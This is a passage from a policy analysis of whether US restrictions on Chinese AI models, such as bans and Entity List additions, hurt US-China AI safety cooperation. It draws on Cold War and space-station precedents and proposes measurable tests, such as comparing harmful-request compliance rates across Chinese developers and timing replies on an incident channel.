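People who expect restrictions to harm cooperation point first to distrust. If each new finding about a Chinese model becomes an argument for banning it, Chinese officials may doubt that safety talks are sincere, and Chinese developers may stop sharing findings. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) quotes analysts who already describe American restrictions as an attempt to protect a technological monopoly. The article appeared in Global Times, so it is better evidence of the official Chinese view than of American motives.

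Beijing sometimes suspends talks to show displeasure. It suspended talks with Washington on climate and some military matters after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. In 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Neither dispute was about technology bans, but Beijing could plausibly suspend AI safety talks in response to them.

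Restrictions could also split testing standards. If Chinese companies can't sell to American customers, they may care only about passing China's own approval test, which checks for political obedience as well as safety. A developer barred from the American market because of its nationality gains nothing there by making its agents harder to hijack.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is some evidence against this last point, because it resisted hijacking well in CAISI's tests even though Zhipu was already on the Entity List. Zhipu evidently had other reasons to improve, perhaps customers in China and elsewhere. But the listing doesn't stop Zhipu from selling to Americans, so a full ban might have weakened its incentives more.

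Rivals have often cooperated while restricting each other's technology. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. In 1988 scientists from both countries measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to improve verification of a treaty. Western governments controlled exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc throughout this period. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, two years after Washington imposed broad controls on AI chips.

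Clear limits may make cooperation easier to defend at home. A president who has kept Chinese models out of military systems can discuss incident reports with Xi without seeming to put those systems at risk. Bessent argued along these lines in November, when he praised both the military agreement and Trump's "very firm line" on chips in the same interview. The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that the limits made the agreement possible.

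For international cooperation, the wording of a restriction probably matters more than whether there is one. Since 2011 Congress has largely barred NASA from working directly with China, and the two countries have run separate space stations. American sanctions on Russia after its invasions of Ukraine allowed for work on the International Space Station, which continued. A ban on DeepSeek in government offices resembles the sanctions on Russia, because officials can still talk to Chinese scientists. Hawley's proposed limits on joint research are closer to the NASA rule.

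### What evidence could separate the arguments

The events of 2026 don't show whether holding back restrictions or imposing them helped cooperation. Washington held back the Entity List additions and later got an AI dialogue, but better relations could have caused both. It also kept imposing other restrictions, and the talks continued. A few summits between the same two leaders are also too small a sample.

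The claim that exclusion weakens a developer's incentive to improve is easier to test. CAISI could give the same harmful requests to new models from DeepSeek, which the order names, and from Chinese companies it doesn't name. Suppose DeepSeek's models answered 60% of these requests before the order and 55% a year later, while the other companies' models went from 50% to 30%. DeepSeek would have improved by 15 points less, which would fit the claim, although one company could fall behind for many reasons. If DeepSeek improved as fast as the others, the claim would look weaker.

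Researchers could estimate the effect on safety research by counting safety papers by the model family they used, before and after a restriction, and comparing countries that adopted it with countries that didn't. A fall in the use of Qwen would be weak evidence of harm if researchers had moved to Olmo. It would be more worrying if there were fewer studies of Chinese models' flaws, because researchers can't do those studies on other models.

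The incident channel will be a better guide to how restrictions affect diplomacy than summit statements. The two governments could send regular test messages and record how long each side takes to answer. If replies slowed after each new restriction and sped up again between restrictions, that would support the claim that restrictions create distrust. The claim would be much weaker if China kept answering promptly after a restriction it had publicly condemned.
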